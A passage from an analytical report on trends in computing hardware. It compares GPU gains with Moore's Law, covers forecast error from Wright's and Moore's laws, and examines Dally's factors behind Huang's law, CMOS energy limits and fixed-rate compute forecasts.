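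The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, partly because Coyle and Hampton chose the breaks at 2005 and 2015 in advance. The working paper's abstract puts the slowdown in the mid-2010s and no earlier, while the abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, puts it in 2010. Yet the largest drop in Coyle and Hampton's average comes after 2005, which fits the end of Dennard scaling.

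### The cost of a transistor

A new manufacturing process puts more transistors on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. It also needs more expensive machines and more steps, so each wafer costs more. If a process fits 60% more transistors on a wafer that costs 60% more, the cost per transistor stays the same. Chipmakers rarely publish these costs, so selling prices have to serve as indirect evidence.

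The number of transistors in Nvidia's GPUs grew 37% a year, from 0.68 billion in the Tesla C870 of 2007 to 208 billion in the B300 of 2025. Launch prices of the company's fastest datacenter GPUs rose about 23% a year over the same period, so buyers got about 12% more transistors per dollar each year, compared with the 58% Moore expected in the late 1960s.

Selling prices also cover memory, packaging and profit, so they are a poor guide to manufacturing cost over short periods. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, 48% more than an A100, but Epoch AI's sales data imply that it sold for about 2.5 times as much in early 2023. H100 buyers therefore got about 40% fewer transistors per dollar, but they got 27% more computation because each transistor did more than twice as much arithmetic, after adjusting for number length.

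### Have GPUs outpaced Moore's Law?

Here are the long-run rates and the accelerator rates on one scale:

| Growth per | Series | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Transistors, microprocessors | 1971–2006 | 47% | 1.8 years |
| Chip | 16-bit speed, Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Dollar | Computers of all kinds (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 45% | 1.9 years |
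| Dollar | Computers of all kinds (Nordhaus) | 1980–2006 | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Dollar | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Dollar | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| Dollar | GPUs, 32-bit, no tensor cores | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Dollar | GPUs, 32-bit, no tensor cores | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Dollar | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
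| Unit of energy | Computers of all kinds (Koomey) | 1946–2009 | 56% | 1.6 years |
| Unit of energy | Computers of all kinds (Koomey) | After 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Unit of energy | Fastest Nvidia GPU each year, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that GPUs have surpassed Moore's Law, because their 16-bit speed doubles in well under two years. This is true per chip, but it compares arithmetic speed with transistor counts. CPUs also used to gain speed faster than they gained transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Intel's desktop processors improved slightly faster in the late 1990s than the best GPUs have since 2007.

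GPU performance per dollar has not grown faster than Moore's Law. It has grown 41% a year for 16-bit computation, which matches Moore's Law's doubling every two years, and 31% a year for 32-bit computation, which is slower. In Nordhaus's series, computation per dollar on ordinary computers grew much faster, at 90% a year between 1980 and 2006. GPU progress looks exceptional mainly when compared with CPU progress over the past two decades.

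A comparison of the C870 and the B300 shows how much of the gain came from extra transistors. The last column removes the roughly tenfold step that Nvidia's chips gained around 2016 and 2017 from 16-bit hardware and tensor cores:

| | Change, 2007–2025 | Per year | Per year without the tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 305× | 37% | 37% |
| 16-bit speed | 6,500× | 63% | 43% |
| 16-bit speed per transistor | 21× | 19% | 4% |
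| 16-bit speed per watt | 1,010× | 47% | 29% |

The number of transistors grew slightly more slowly than Moore's Law predicts, even though the B300 uses two pieces of silicon. Counting only one of them, growth was 32% a year. GPUs outpaced Moore's Law because each transistor now does far more 16-bit arithmetic, and about three quarters of that improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from a single step.

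### A new carrier or a temporary gain

On one reading of this record, specialised chips are continuing a long exponential trend. Rapid progress began two decades before Moore's article and continued through vacuum tubes, separate transistors and microprocessors. It has recovered from a slowdown before, since the slowest post-war decade in Nordhaus's data came immediately before the fastest. If accelerators are the next technology in this sequence, the decline of CPUs is weak evidence about the future of AI hardware.

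Coyle and Hampton offer a partial test of this reading. They combined their CPU series with Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs, but had no figures for how much computing people do on each, so they tried different weights. If GPUs did half of all computing by 2022, computation per dollar grew 21% a year after 2015, almost the same as the 23% of the previous decade. If they did only 5%, growth fell to 4%. Weighting by GPUs' share of the world's top supercomputers gives 15%. GPUs therefore kept computing as a whole on its recent trend only if much of the work had moved to them.

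The rival interpretation is that specialisation has added a temporary gain to a slowing trend. Without the tenfold step, the energy efficiency of Nvidia's best GPUs grew 29% a year, close to the 31% that Koomey found for ordinary computers after 2000. Growth in computation per dollar also slowed for the 470 GPUs, whose speeds exclude tensor cores. It fell from 39% a year before 2015 to 21% after, with non-overlapping 95% intervals (33% to 45% and 12% to 30%).

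Moore's 1975 breakdown of the growth in component counts is a useful precedent. Counts had followed what looked like a single trend for 16 years, but about two fifths of the growth, measured in logarithms, came from design improvements that were nearly exhausted. When those ran out, the growth rate roughly halved, then stayed near that level for three decades because the other sources of growth continued.

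The evidence favours the second reading of the years since 2007, at least for energy efficiency. It is weaker evidence about the future. Without the step, speed per chip grows 43% a year. To keep it growing at 63%, designers would have to find another tenfold gain every 18 years. Steps of that size have happened before. Around 1960, when transistors were replacing vacuum tubes, the most and least efficient computers on the market differed by a factor of about 100 in energy use. But such steps have come at irregular intervals, and the GPU record is too short to show how often to expect them.

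## How well past rates have predicted later ones

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation on dozens of technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. In these tests, extrapolation worked, but its errors were much larger than the confidence intervals around most hardware trends would suggest. For a technology about as erratic as computer hardware, the 90% range after ten years extends roughly a factor of four to six above and below the central forecast.

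### Improvement with time or with production

Two rules are common in this field. The generalised form of Moore's Law has cost falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, has cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total ever made) doubles. In symbols:

- Moore: cost = B × e^(−μt)
- Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

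Here t is time, x is cumulative production, B is a constant, and μ and w determine how fast cost falls. If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of unbroken data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For every possible starting year, they fitted each rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. One rule, which combined Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors.

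The square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon. It started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the rule, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. At the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is wrong by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty. (The paper's summary figure of 2.5% a year is the growth of the square root, so it is not the yearly growth of the error itself.)

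Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

### Why the two laws agree, and when they part

Wright's law and Moore's law predict almost equally well because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, they are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production grows at a log rate g and cost falls at a log rate μ, the exponent w in Wright's law equals μ/g. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report that the cost of transistors fell at a log rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582. These rates imply a w of 0.86, close to the direct estimate of 0.85.

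Cumulative production grows more smoothly than yearly production, because one year's boom or slump is small next to everything made before it. For DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, the log growth rate had a standard deviation of 0.25 for yearly production and 0.13 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

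When production suddenly speeds up, Wright's law predicts faster improvement, while Moore's law predicts no change in the rate of improvement. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test which is right. AI chips are now an example, since quarterly spending on them rose 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's sales data.

Suppose the cost of computation has been falling at a log rate of 0.30 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.60, and a surge then doubles production growth to 1.20:

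| What drives improvement | Growth in computation per dollar before the surge | After the surge | Gain over five years after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only (Moore) | 35% a year | 35% a year | 4.5× |
| Time and production equally | 35% | 57% | 9.5× |
| Production only (Wright) | 35% | 82% | 20× |

The best evidence on surges comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered huge quantities of military goods for reasons that had little to do with price. In peacetime data, some of the link between production and cost exists because lower prices lead people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that the passage of time and growing production experience contributed roughly equally to the wartime fall in costs. That favours the middle row, although wartime manufacturing may be a poor guide to chips.

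The AI chip record is inconclusive about Wright's law. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, spending rose sevenfold while performance per dollar barely improved, which seems to count against the law. But prices include the seller's margin, so strong demand could have hidden a fall in production cost. New chips also take years to design, so experience gained in 2023 might only improve later products.

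### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They treat log cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + shock

The shocks average zero and have standard deviation σ. Each one changes the level permanently, so a bad year puts all later costs above the old trend line. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change over the past m years. For a horizon of τ years, the variance of the error in log cost is

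σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks, each of which adds σ² to the variance. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m. Over τ years the error is multiplied by τ, and its variance by τ².

With σ = 0.2, m = 18 and τ = 10, the standard deviation is 0.2 × √15.6 = 0.79. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations (1.30 in log terms) each way, which is a factor of 3.7 above or below the central forecast.

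To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead and each using only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, probably because shocks are correlated, so a good year tends to follow another good year. They let each shock equal v_t + θv_(t−1), where v_t is that year's new surprise and θ is the share of last year's surprise that carries over. A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors. Over long horizons, this multiplies the variance of the errors by about (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²), or 1.9.

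The next table keeps σ = 0.2 and m = 18 and uses their full formula for correlated shocks. The last column assumes a central forecast of 35% growth a year.

| Horizon | 90% range, independent shocks | 90% range, correlated shocks | Average yearly growth, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4× either side | 1.4× | −4% to 89% |
| 5 years | 2.3× | 3.0× | 9% to 68% |
| 10 years | 3.7× | 5.7× | 13% to 61% |
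| 20 years | 8.5× | 18× | 17% to 56% |

The right values of σ and θ for AI chips are uncertain. Faster-improving technologies tend to be more erratic, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship suggests a σ of about 0.25 for a technology that improves 35% a year. That widens the ten-year range for independent shocks from 3.7× to 5.1×. Transistors had a σ of 0.24 and DRAM 0.38. But shocks in those two series were only weakly correlated, with θ below 0.2. At σ = 0.2, a θ of 0.19 gives a ten-year range of 4.4×, well below 5.7×.

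The test also relied partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude. Even among the remaining 53, progress at the longest horizons tended to be slower than forecast, though this difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

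A surge in production makes forecasts from Wright's law less certain even if the law is true. In Lafond and colleagues' version of the formula, doubling the growth of cumulative production roughly quadruples the τ²/m term, because any error in w is multiplied by twice as much growth. In the ten-year example with independent shocks, the range widens from 3.7× to 6.5×.

### Narrow slopes and short windows

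Epoch AI's 2022 estimate has a 95% interval of 29% to 36% a year. Over ten years, those rates give gains of 13× and 22×, both within a factor of 1.3 of the central 17×. The random-walk formula, with σ = 0.2 and 15 years of data, gives a much wider 90% range of 4× to 64× for the same ten years.

The regression interval is so much narrower partly because it covers uncertainty in the slope but not future shocks. It also treats the study's 470 chips as independent, but they span only 15 years, and a shock such as a shortage or a delayed manufacturing process affects every chip released around the same time. If shocks accumulate with σ = 0.2, even the underlying rate over those 15 years has a 95% interval of about 20% to 47%. Epoch AI's own range was a little wider than its regression interval, since it considered only doubling times below two years or above three implausible, which allows 26%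 to 41% a year.

Short records can give misleading growth rates because chips improve in steps. Suppose performance per dollar doubles with each new generation, and generations arrive every 2.5 years, for a long-run rate of 32% a year. Three years of data would include one or two new generations, giving a measured rate of 26% or 59% a year. Twelve years would include four or five, giving 26% or 33%. In Epoch AI's purchase data, the rate was 6% a year up to mid-2024 and about 100% a year afterwards. Over five years, the first rate would produce a 1.3-fold gain and the second a 32-fold gain.

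Farmer and Lafond found that longer records improved forecasts, at least up to the 16 years they tested in detail. This is a good reason to base forecasts on a long record of comparable chips rather than on the latest product cycle, unless there is specific evidence that the old trend has ended.

### A 2023 trend, checked against later chips

Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study gives doubling times for five quantities. A reader could have applied them to Nvidia's H100, from 2022, to forecast the company's best chip of 2025, which turned out to be the B300:

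| Quantity | Doubling time in the study (90% interval) | Forecast gain over three years | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.3 years (2.1–2.6) | 2.5× (2.2–2.7) | 2.3× |
| Speed per watt | 3.0 years (2.7–3.3) | 2.0× (1.9–2.2) | 1.4× |
| Speed per dollar | 2.1 years (1.6–2.9) | 2.7× (2.0–3.7) | 1.9× |
| Memory capacity | 4 years (3–6) | 1.7× (1.4–2.0) | 3.5× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years (3–5) | 1.7× (1.5–2.0) | 2.4× |

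The actual gains in the first three rows are for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, while the study's trends are for 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores. The price comparison uses Epoch AI's later sales data. Counting the B300's 4-bit speed would raise the gain per dollar from 1.9× to 2.9×, slightly above the central forecast.

Only speed falls within the range that the study's slope intervals imply. With σ = 0.2 and 13 years of data, the random-walk formula gives a 90% range of a factor of 1.9 either side of each forecast, which covers every quantity except memory capacity. Allowing for correlated shocks widens the range to a factor of 2.2, which covers all five. This supports the formula only weakly, because all five gains come from the same pair of chips and σ is assumed.

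Efficiency improved more slowly than forecast. Memory improved much faster, probably because large language models had made it more valuable and Nvidia designed its chips accordingly. Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose data run to 2025, find that memory capacity and bandwidth double every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Extrapolating even that faster trend would have predicted a gain of only about 1.9× over the three years.

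## Where the gains come from and how far they can go

Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will persist. For AI chips, engineers can identify the causes and roughly estimate how much each contributed. The peak speed of Nvidia's chips rose 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024, and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes only a threefold gain to smaller transistors. Most of the rest came from design changes that chipmakers can make only a few times.

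### Huang's law and its five factors

In a 2018 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced what he called a new law. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's Law. Those gains work out to 90% and 58% a year. According to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum named the claim Huang's law. People now use the name mostly for the speed of AI chips.

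Dally has broken the gain down into factors and updated them as new chips came out. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, counted a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the series to twelve years, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024:

| Source of gain | Factor | Per year | Share of growth (in logarithms) |
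|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number (32 down to 4) | 32× | 33% | 41% |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5× | 23% | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 3× | 10% | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 6% | 8% |
| Two dies instead of one | 2× | 6% | 8% |
| Product | 4,800× | 103% | 100% |

A die is a single piece of silicon, and chipmaking machines can print dies only up to a fixed size. The B200 joins two dies of that maximum size. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that Nvidia "kind of cheated" by calling the pair one GPU. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same period, or 81% a year, so power per GPU quadrupled.

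**Fewer bits.** To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Dally therefore credits the steps from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 with a factor of 4 each. The step from 8 to 4 bits contributes the remaining factor of 2.

Halving the number of bits saves less energy in other operations than in multiplication. Dally's 2023 slides put a 32-bit multiplication at 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit one at 1.1, a ratio of 3.4, but the ratio for additions is only 2.3. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its bits. On data sheets, each halving usually just doubles the speed, so the three halvings account for a factor of 8, and the remaining factor of 4 must come from elsewhere.

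**Matrix instructions.** Before a GPU can calculate, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers to work on. In Dally's example, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and one addition together use 1.5, so overhead takes 95% of the energy. The tensor cores of 2017 introduced an instruction that does 128 operations at once. Its arithmetic uses 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30, or 21% of the total. Energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold gain, close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

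**Smaller transistors.** Dally attributes a 3× gain, judged by performance per watt, to Nvidia's move from "28 nanometre" to "4 nanometre" manufacturing processes. The names suggest a sevenfold gain, but he points out that the spacing between wires shrank by slightly less than 3×.

Dally's 3× probably understates what manufacturing contributed, because it covers only the energy saved. Transistor counts on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs have also grown 37% a year since 2007, or about 44-fold every twelve years, and some of the extra transistors went into the matrix units.

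### How much of the rate is precision

Dally's chart counts all operations equally, whether the chip worked in 32 bits, as in 2012, or in 4, as in 2024. It also assumes that half the numbers in newer chips' calculations are zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider Huang's law inflated because it mixes number formats.

The B200's own figures allow a correction. Without sparsity, 20,000 trillion operations a second becomes 10,000 trillion, and going back from 4 bits to 16 leaves about 2,500 trillion. The gain since the K20X is then about 630-fold, or 71% a year instead of 103%. Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year is 68.7%, so the two accounts agree once they count the same thing. (Both still include the step from 32 bits to 16.)

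Dally's count is easier to defend for running models than for training them. Nvidia's 4-bit format is more accurate than plain 4-bit numbers. Every group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the total to 4.5 bits per number but lets each group have its own range. The format also clips outliers, because four bits can represent only 16 values, and stretching them to cover a few extreme numbers would leave large gaps where most of the numbers lie. Dally says that choosing the best cut-off makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

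According to the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), the record of a November 2024 workshop, Dally said that Nvidia's chips lose no accuracy when running models, but that precision is harder to reduce in training. A company that serves models in 4-bit arithmetic has received the whole gain from lower precision, but one that trains in 16 bits has not.

### What is left in each source

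Matrix instructions can make GPUs only slightly more efficient than they are now. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would raise efficiency by only about 12%.

Chipmakers can shorten numbers further, but not much further. They have already gone from 16 bits to 4, and the two halvings left before a single bit would make chips 4 times faster if each doubles the speed. Dally said in the 2026 talk that designers can go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that clever coding can even average less than one bit per value, but he expects the next step to be harder than the one from 32 bits to 16.

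The factor of 2 from sparsity is a one-time gain from Nvidia's two-in-four pattern. A stricter pattern, with one non-zero in four, could double the speed again if models stayed accurate with it. Progress on sparsity has been slow. Dally co-wrote a paper in 2015 showing that developers could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy, but Nvidia needed about five years and several failed designs to turn this into a working product.

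Unlike the other design changes, a manufacturer can repeat this one by adding a third or fourth die. But extra dies raise speed per GPU without raising performance per unit of silicon, and they improve performance per dollar only if the larger package costs less than the separate chips would. Smaller transistors are therefore the only source of efficiency in the table that has kept recurring, at about 10% a year, and Dally expects diminishing returns from them.

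The mix of gains changed in the latest step of the series. Between the 2023 version of the breakdown and the 2024 version, which added the B200, the factor for number formats rose from 16 to 32 and the factor for transistors rose from 2.5 to 3. The B200 also introduced a second die. Matrix instructions and sparsity contributed no further gain. At 8 bits, the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but each of its two dies is only 1.25 times as fast as an H100.

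### What this does to an extrapolated trend

One way to project future growth is to exclude gains that cannot recur. By Dally's factors, smaller transistors and larger chips together increase speed per GPU by 16% a year, compared with 103% for the full series.

That method would have badly underestimated recent progress, because one-off gains kept arriving often enough to look like a trend. Slides from a 2021 MLSys talk by Dally showed a 317-fold gain in eight years, or 105% a year, with the same main ingredients of shorter numbers, matrix instructions, sparsity and better manufacturing. From the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024, peak speed rose another 16-fold, or 100% a year. A forecaster who had ruled out 4-bit arithmetic and a second die would have expected at most a fourfold gain over those four years.

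The case for expecting a slowdown now is that the remaining steps are too small to sustain growth of 103% a year. Suppose that over the next six years designers halve the number of bits twice, doubling speed each time, while smaller transistors and extra silicon keep adding 16% a year. Speed would rise about tenfold, or 46% a year, and growth would then drop to 16% a year unless designers found a new source of gains. Growth of 103% a year would give a 70-fold gain over the same six years.

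Dally's forecasts have varied. At the 2024 workshop he said number formats and complex instructions were largely exhausted as sources of improvement, and he looked to sparsity for the next gains. In his slides from that day, he forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement combined. At the old rate of 81% a year, hardware would achieve that gain in less than four years. By 2026 he saw "room for a bunch of doublings" below 4 bits. His optimism is informative because he knows what is in Nvidia's unreleased chips, but he also has an interest in customers expecting large gains.

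### Earlier arguments for a wall

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued that specialised chips depend on better transistors more than they appear to. Much of a designer's freedom comes from having more transistors to arrange, so when their number stops growing, the gains from rearranging them should shrink too. Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured the return on specialisation by dividing a chip's total gain by the part due to better transistors.

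On Dally's figures, that return is 1,600-fold (4,800 ÷ 3), or 800-fold if the second die also counts as extra transistors. Most of it came from removing instruction overhead and bits that AI models turned out not to need. Much of that waste has now gone, so the return is weaker evidence against a wall than it looks, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument is stronger now than it was in 2019.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) forecast that the end of transistor scaling would make GPU performance level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. It assumed that transistors could not shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. The H100's ordinary 32-bit cores reach 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the forecast limit is 1.5 to 15 times higher. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest because AI developers get most of their computation from matrix units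 that use shorter number formats.

### The energy limit of ordinary chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which a transistor represents a 1 or a 0 by holding electric charge or releasing it. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how little energy such a chip could use per operation. They based the estimate on 4-bit arithmetic to get an optimistic limit.

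The starting point is Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A transistor working this close to the limit would make constant errors because heat could randomly flip its bits. Reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy, or more.

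One operation also takes many switches. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, and control circuits add more. Each switch also has to charge a wire. The formula is

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

where N is the number of switches, Q the energy per switch, C the capacitance per metre of wire, L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage.

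| Quantity | Range | Middle of the range (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

With the middle values, switching and wires each use a little over 5 × 10^-17 joules, which allows about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15. Their figure is lower because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 either way.

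Voltage is a large source of uncertainty because wire energy varies 36-fold across the range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Today's chips run at around 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but a transistor's on and off states are barely distinguishable at that voltage, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving.

To compare the limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues divided it by 16 to convert it to 16 bits, following the square rule for multiplication. The converted limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. If speed per watt keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit 21 years after the H100, around 2043. If it grows 55% a year, Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate for the fastest GPUs, chips would reach the limit around 2034. A fivefold error in the limit would move the 2043 date by about six years.

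The remaining room for improvement also depends on the number format. Nvidia's B300 does about 2 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits and 1.3 × 10^13 at 4 bits, which is about 140 times below the limit for 16 bits and 370 times below the limit for 4 bits. The gap is wider at 4 bits because the square rule predicts that moving from 16 bits to 4 makes operations 16 times more efficient, but on the B300 they become only about six times more efficient.

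Nvidia's prototype accelerator, a research chip described in Dally's 2023 slides, has already come closer to the limit, within a factor of about 50. It reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its input numbers were zeros and it ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its working range. Its clock speed varied from 152 to 1,760 megahertz across that range, so the most efficient setting presumably gave up most of the speed, and a buyer would need many more chips to do the same work.

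Memory may stop progress well before arithmetic does. Ho and colleagues based their wire lengths on the arithmetic unit alone. They list the energy needed to read main memory on current hardware as about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching a 4-bit number takes about 20 picojoules, as much as 94,000 operations at the limit. Unless memory improves too, a chip near the limit would have to reuse each number tens of thousands of times before arithmetic used more energy than fetching. Generating text one token at a time allows far less reuse.

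### Designs that could get past it

The estimate covers only conventional digital chips. Its main assumption is that the energy stored in a transistor or wire turns to heat every time it switches. Reversible, or adiabatic, computing would instead recover most of that energy by moving charge gradually. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for such a chip as long as it erases no information. But moving charge gradually takes time, and Ho and colleagues consider the approach very hard to implement in digital CMOS.

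Optical links can reduce the energy used to move data, because the energy needed to send a signal down a wire grows with distance, while for light in a fibre it hardly changes. At the 2024 workshop, Miloš Popovic of Ayar Labs, which develops optical links, reported a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency from experiments with optically connected GPUs. He thought the manufacturing industry needed another two to three years to have a large effect. Such links would help most with large models spread over many chips, and would do little to reduce the energy used for arithmetic inside each chip.

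Other designs calculate inside the memory, or use continuous voltages instead of digital bits. In 2024, IBM had a brain-inspired prototype that was extremely efficient but could run only small models. Forecasters can't get a growth rate from any of these designs, but the designs are good reasons to treat the CMOS limit as the end of one technology and not of progress in general.

### The ceiling in GATE

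*GATE* turns the CMOS limit into a maximum for hardware efficiency per dollar. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, the 4-bit limit.
2. Assume that electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *GATE* rounds this to 10^24.
3. Spread the total over ten years of use, which gives 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar.

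The model's starting value is 10^18, so hardware can improve 100,000-fold. But that starting value comes from an H100 doing 10^15 16-bit operations a second, while the ceiling is for 4-bit operations. *GATE* itself gives the 16-bit limit as about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which would lower the ceiling to about 10^22 and the possible gain to 10,000-fold.

Using 4 bits throughout gives a similar answer. A B300 does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or 4.4 × 10^23 a year. At $43,500, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the GB300, that is 10^19 FLOP per year per dollar, about one ten-thousandth of the ceiling. The mismatch in precision therefore overstates the possible progress by roughly one order of magnitude.

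Even the smaller figure is mostly about prices. For the H100 at 16 bits, the 10,000-fold gain breaks down into

207 (energy efficiency) × 10 (cheaper electricity) × 5 (cheaper hardware)

The last factor arises because the ceiling counts only the cost of electricity. An H100 costs about five times as much to buy as to power for ten years, and the calculation assumes that this gap closes. With electricity at today's price, the 16-bit ceiling would be about 10^21 and the possible gain would be about 1,000-fold.

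The ten-year lifetime is another loose assumption. Elsewhere, *GATE* assumes that hardware wears out at 30% a year, which implies an average life of a little over three years. Spreading the same total over that shorter life would triple the yearly ceiling.

*GATE* acknowledges that other bottlenecks may bind first and that maximising FLOP per joule and joules per dollar separately may not give the true maximum. Nvidia's prototype illustrates the second problem, since its most efficient voltage was probably a poor one for speed per dollar. Users of the model can set the ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25, a range that includes both of the 16-bit versions. The choice matters long before hardware nears the ceiling, because *GATE* slows growth steadily as the remaining distance shrinks.

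## Compute forecasts that assume a fixed rate

The simplest way to use a hardware rate is to hold it constant and multiply. If efficiency grows by a factor h each year and the matching input by a factor q, then after t years

compute = starting compute × (h × q)^t

The input can be spending, silicon area or power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), for example, uses spending. The largest cloud companies raise their capital spending about 70% a year and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the compute these companies buy should grow about 2.2× a year (1.7 × 1.3).

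New compute actually grew 2.7× in 2025, on the same 70% growth in spending. Compute per dollar of capital spending therefore rose 59%, about twice the assumed rate. Part of that increase came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and part probably came from companies spending a larger share of their budgets on chips. A fixed rate averages over product cycles, so it can be far off in any single year.

### Forecasts from 2020 and 2023

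Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast used this method to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and evolution as reference points, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. In the central case, Cotra assumed that the cost of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, so computation per dollar would grow 32% a year. Two years later, Epoch AI estimated the same rate from data on 470 GPUs.

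Cotra also capped the total improvement, but such a cap has little effect in the near term. At a 2.5-year halving time, computation becomes a thousand times cheaper in 25 years and a million times cheaper in 50, so a hard limit at a millionfold would not take effect until 2070. Progress would slow earlier if it approached the limit gradually.

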